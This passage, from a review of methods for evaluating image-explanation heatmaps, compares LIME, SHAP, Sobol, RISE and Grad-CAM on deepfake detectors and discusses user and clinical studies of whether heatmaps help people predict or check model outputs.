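| LIME | 0.245 / 0.205 | 0.484 / 0.392 | 0.559 / 0.378 | 0.197 / 0.056 |
| SHAP | 0.450 / 0.249 | 0.637 / 0.482 | 0.543 / 0.430 | 0.344 / 0.129 |
| Sobol | 0.490 / 0.383 | 0.512 / 0.555 | 0.574 / 0.506 | 0.313 / 0.152 |
| RISE | 0.686 / 0.618 | 0.622 / 0.784 | 0.734 / 0.830 | 0.513 / 0.322 |

LIME and SHAP improved on all four kinds of forgery. RISE got worse on Face2Face and FaceSwap, and Sobol got slightly worse on Face2Face. The paper doesn't explain these exceptions.

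The change also reordered the methods. On Face2Face, Sobol beat SHAP with the usual content (0.512 to 0.637, lower is better), but SHAP beat Sobol with pixels from the copy (0.482 to 0.555). The two also swapped places on NeuralTextures, and LIME overtook SHAP on FaceSwap. Grad-CAM++ doesn't hide any part of the image, so its 2024 results still apply. RISE had beaten Grad-CAM++ on Face2Face and lost to it on NeuralTextures, but both results reversed when RISE used pixels from the copy.

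When all four methods use the copy's pixels as filling, the order is LIME, SHAP, Sobol, RISE for every kind of forgery. With the usual fillings, the order was different for each kind. The original comparison used average colour for LIME, blur for SHAP and Sobol, and black for RISE, so its ranking partly reflected the fillings. In 2024, LIME shared its superpixels with the test, and it may still benefit from them because it again used SLIC with about 50 segments.

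It is less clear whether the new heatmaps are more faithful. The test scores a heatmap by adding optimised noise to the marked segments and checking whether the detector changes its verdict. The new heatmaps are themselves made by replacing regions with pixels that contain noise from the same algorithm, optimised for the same purpose, so this looks like another case of a test favouring methods that resemble it.

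The team anticipates this objection and replies that producing the explanation and evaluating it do not overlap, because the copy has noise over the whole image, while the test creates new noise only in the highest-ranked segments. This rules out the simplest kind of circularity, in which the test reuses the noise that produced the heatmap.

It doesn't rule out a common definition of importance. Suppose a fake's hair contains no trace of forgery and doesn't affect the detector's verdict, but adding faint noise to the hair can push the detector towards "real". Covering the hair with grey might leave the score unchanged, and LIME would correctly leave the hair unmarked. Replacing the hair with pixels from the noisy copy would lower the score, so LIME would mark it. LIME would then do better on the noise test, because noise in the hair does change the verdict. The new heatmap would show where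 the detector is easy to mislead, but it would be a poor guide to why the detector called the image fake.

The results for RISE and Sobol show that the advantage isn't automatic, since a purely circular test should have improved every method's score. But they don't show that LIME's and SHAP's gains reflect greater faithfulness. The team also presents one example of each of the four kinds of forgery, in which the new heatmaps seem to follow the manipulated areas more closely, but four images are too few to settle the matter. Measuring how well the heatmaps overlap with the altered pixels across the whole test set would be more informative because it involves no noise, although it would have the usual weakness of localisation scores.

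## What people prefer and what helps them

Most of the scores so far can rank heatmaps without anyone looking at them. User studies show the heatmaps to people, but different studies measure different things. Some measure which heatmaps people like or trust. Others test whether heatmaps help people predict the model's output or make better decisions of their own, such as whether to accept a diagnosis. A method can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

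### Which heatmap people choose

*Evaluating the performance of the LIME and Grad-CAM explanation methods* (Cian, van Gemert and Lengyel, 2020) compares the two methods on a convolutional network that names the LEGO bricks in a photograph. Ten participants answered ten questions each. Each question showed a photograph with its LIME and Grad-CAM heatmaps, without naming the methods, and asked which one made them trust the system more. On average, 80% chose Grad-CAM.

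This is weak evidence because there were so few participants. Ten people choosing at random would split 8 to 2 or more unevenly about 11% of the time. Cian and colleagues also withheld the network's predictions so that participants wouldn't be swayed by whether they were right, but this meant that participants couldn't judge whether a heatmap fitted the prediction. The researchers acknowledge that their evaluation was informal.

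It's also unclear whether the network deserved more trust. It was right about whether a type of brick was present 84.7% of the time. The photographs show at most ten of the 85 types, so always answering "absent" would be right at least 88% of the time. (The team had trained the network to avoid missing bricks, at the cost of false alarms.)

A larger study from 2024, *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging*, asked 26 medical experts about LIME and Grad-CAM heatmaps for pneumonia and COVID-19. Most preferred Grad-CAM, but they were neutral on whether the explanations increased their trust in AI. The viewers in the study by Pino and colleagues, however, chose Kernel SHAP over Grad-CAM for fake videos.

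### Predicting the model's output

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, propose a stricter test, in which people understand a model only if they can predict what it will do. Their experiment had three sessions, each with two steps:

1. The participant studies five images together with the model's predictions and heatmaps.
2. The participant predicts the model's output for seven new images, without heatmaps.

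Each participant saw only one kind of heatmap. A baseline group saw none, and a control group saw heatmaps that marked eye-catching areas without using the model. The usefulness of a method is

Utility = (accuracy of people trained with heatmaps) / (accuracy of people trained without)

so a value of 1 means that the heatmaps made no difference. The team recruited 1,150 people online and had about 30 per group after screening. There were three tasks, and within each task all the heatmaps explained the same model. The first used a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the background. The second used two plant families with similar leaves, and the third used kit foxes and red foxes, which ResNet-50 often confuses. An asterisk marks a significant improvement over no heatmap.

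| Heatmap | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

In a task with images of wolves and huskies, people trained with Grad-CAM heatmaps predicted the classifier's output correctly 82% of the time, compared with 62% for people trained without heatmaps. The classifier was wrong on half the images, so recognising the animal was not enough to predict its output. Colin and colleagues call SmoothGrad the most useful method, presumably because it helped significantly in two tasks, but Grad-CAM comes first when the three utilities are averaged, with 1.11 against 1.09. The study did not test LIME.

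No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest this is because a heatmap shows where the evidence is but not what it is. If the heatmap marks the ears of both foxes, a user still doesn't know whether the model responds to their shape, size or colour. In support, they found heatmaps less useful when the marked areas of the two classes looked alike. Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from only three tasks, which also differed in their models and images.

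### Deciding whether the model is right

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested whether heatmaps help people notice a model's mistakes. They showed 320 people photographs with the label that ResNet-34 had predicted and its confidence, and asked whether the label was correct. Depending on the group, participants also saw one of the following:

- a Grad-CAM heatmap
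- a heatmap from Extremal Perturbation, a perturbation method that searches for the small set of pixels that maximises the class score
- a heatmap from a salient-object detector, which marks the most prominent object without using ResNet-34
- the three most similar training photographs of the predicted class.

The team had dropped the plain gradient, integrated gradients and SHAP after a pilot study because their heatmaps were too noisy to be useful. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

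| Shown besides label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Salient object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three training photographs | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, the three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly, and people who saw training photographs did significantly better than those who saw Grad-CAM. On dog breeds, people who saw Extremal Perturbation heatmaps or training photographs did significantly worse than those who saw neither. In a follow-up with 11 machine-learning researchers, the six who saw training photographs were right 76.7% of the time and the five who saw Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time, but these groups are very small.

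These images were much harder than usual because ResNet-34 had misclassified two thirds of them, half of those after deliberate tampering. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also estimated the results for ordinary photographs, weighting easy and hard ones by how often they occur. On ImageNet, accuracy was 84.8% without a heatmap and up to 88.8% with one. A rule that accepted every label above a set confidence got 80.8%. Accuracy with each of the three kinds of heatmap was roughly 6 to 8 percentage points higher than with this rule, even for the salient-object heatmap, which contains no information about ResNet-34. So at least some of the benefit may come from pointing out the object, which doesn't require a faithful heatmap.

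In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 participants each. They tested Grad-CAM and three networks with built-in explanations, so their results don't compare explanation methods on the same model. Participants who saw a bird species classifier's prediction with its Grad-CAM heatmap judged 72.4% of the correct predictions to be correct, but also 67.2% of the wrong ones.

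In a harder task, participants saw heatmaps for four possible species, without the names, and had to pick the correct one. With Grad-CAM, they succeeded 71.2% of the time when the network was right but only 26.4% when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The heatmaps therefore did almost nothing to help participants correct the network's mistakes. Participants still valued explanations, and on average would switch to a model without them only if it was 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9% for high-risk ones.

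The bird studies also show that a faithful heatmap can be hard to read. BagNet, one of the networks with built-in explanations, makes a heatmap for each class and predicts the class whose heatmap has the highest sum. To find its prediction, participants only had to pick the most strongly coloured of four heatmaps. They picked the right one 50.4% of the time when BagNet's prediction was correct and 30.0% when it was wrong.

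### Whether automatic scores predict human benefit

Colin and colleagues compared how useful each method was with its deletion score and found a weak relationship that was, if anything, negative. Some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful. They conclude that more faithful heatmaps don't necessarily help people more. Their result is clearer evidence against the deletion score than against faithfulness itself, because the score favours sharp heatmaps and can be distorted by out-of-distribution inputs.

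Nguyen and colleagues tested whether localisation scores correlate with human accuracy. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.22 for overlap (IoU) and 0.21 for the pointing game. For Grad-CAM on dogs and Extremal Perturbation on both sets, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. But they calculated these figures only from photographs that ResNet-34 had classified correctly, where the right decision was always to accept the label, so the figures can't show whether well-placed heatmaps help people catch mistakes. Kim and colleagues also found almost no correlation between the localisation of Grad-CAM heatmaps and participants' confidence in the predictions.

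The heatmaps compared in all these studies differed in sharpness and complexity as well as faithfulness. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, varied only faithfulness. They invented a classifier of line graphs, so they knew exactly which stretch of each graph determined its class. The 200 participants saw heatmaps that overlapped with this stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, the participants used the heatmaps to predict the classifier's output for 20 more graphs.

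Participants did worse with 70% and 55% overlap than with 100%, but no worse with 55% than with 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect heatmaps, only some participants did much better than chance. Faithfulness therefore helped people predict the output, though small differences in a faithfulness score may not matter to a user. The overlap percentages don't translate into deletion or insertion scores, so the experiment doesn't show how large a difference in those scores would have to be to matter.

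Baer and colleagues also asked participants to rate the explanations and their own experience. The ratings correlated with accuracy only when the heatmaps were completely correct. This is a problem for preference studies, because real heatmaps are rarely perfect and users can't tell how faithful they are.

### Doctors and people looking for forgeries

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. The median study had ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias. They counted 23 of the 34 studies that measured diagnostic decisions as positive.

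That count overstates the benefit of heatmaps, because some studies measured the effect of the prediction and the explanation together. In one study counted as positive, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the model's prediction and 88.5% with a SmoothGrad heatmap as well. The gain from the heatmap was not statistically significant, and some of it may come from practice, since they always saw the heatmap last.

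The same problem affects *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*. The accuracy of three radiologists rose from 96.7% to 99.9% with Grad-CAM, but they had already read every image once without it. The study tested no other method. *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, which reports interviews with heart specialists about AI explanations, describes this as a common limitation.

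Results from clinical practice are less encouraging. Ud Din and colleagues describe a trial in which 45 emergency physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps while treating patients, and did not change their diagnoses. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) gives a reason to expect little extra help from Grad-CAM on networks that average their last feature maps, because the heatmap only shows how the evidence already summed in the class score is spread across the image. The heatmap therefore adds no independent evidence, although a doctor might still notice that the marked area makes no medical sense.

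Explanations may also fail to stop doctors from accepting a wrong answer. In another study in the review, clinicians preferred SHAP in 58% of cases, yet they followed the model in 86% of the cases where its answer was deliberately made wrong. Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested this kind of risk, and two of those six found that explanations made it worse.

Two recent user studies on forged images compared written explanations rather than heatmaps. In *LayLens* (2025), 15 participants preferred simplified explanations to complex ones 65.3% of the time, and 80% felt more confident about detecting deepfakes in future. In *XPlainVerse* (2026), participants preferred the benchmark's complex explanations to human-written ones in 61.8% of comparisons, but more of them considered its simple explanations useful for ordinary users. These figures record opinions, so they don't show whether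 anyone became better at spotting fakes.

### Whether human benefit should decide the ranking

Colin and colleagues argue that explanations exist to help users, so methods should be judged by whether they help. A complete list of a network's weights would be perfectly faithful but useless to almost everyone. They also argue that their test guards against heatmaps that are merely persuasive, because a user who learns the wrong rule from a heatmap will make wrong predictions.

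Others worry that people will accept a heatmap because it marks what they expected to see. *AttributionLab* (2023) calls this confirmation bias, and *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) warns that a plausible heatmap on a brain scan isn't evidence that the model relies on the tumour. In *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, Grad-CAM++ matched pathologists' outlines best, but SHAP had the best faithfulness score.

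This objection is strong against preference studies and weaker against prediction tests, but an unfaithful heatmap can pass prediction tests too. Suppose a classifier recognises wolves by snow, and every snowy photograph also contains bare trees. A heatmap that wrongly marks the trees would still let people predict the classifier's output, until they saw a photograph with bare trees and no snow. Similarly, in the experiment by Baer and colleagues, some participants predicted the output accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier used.

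The right test therefore depends on what the heatmap is for. A hospital that wants fewer missed tumours could reasonably use any heatmap that improves its doctors' decisions, even one that ignores the detector, as long as the trial included enough cases where the detector was wrong. An inspector who needs to know whether the detector relies on the tumour or on a mark left by the scanner needs a faithful heatmap, and better decisions by doctors wouldn't show that the heatmap is faithful.
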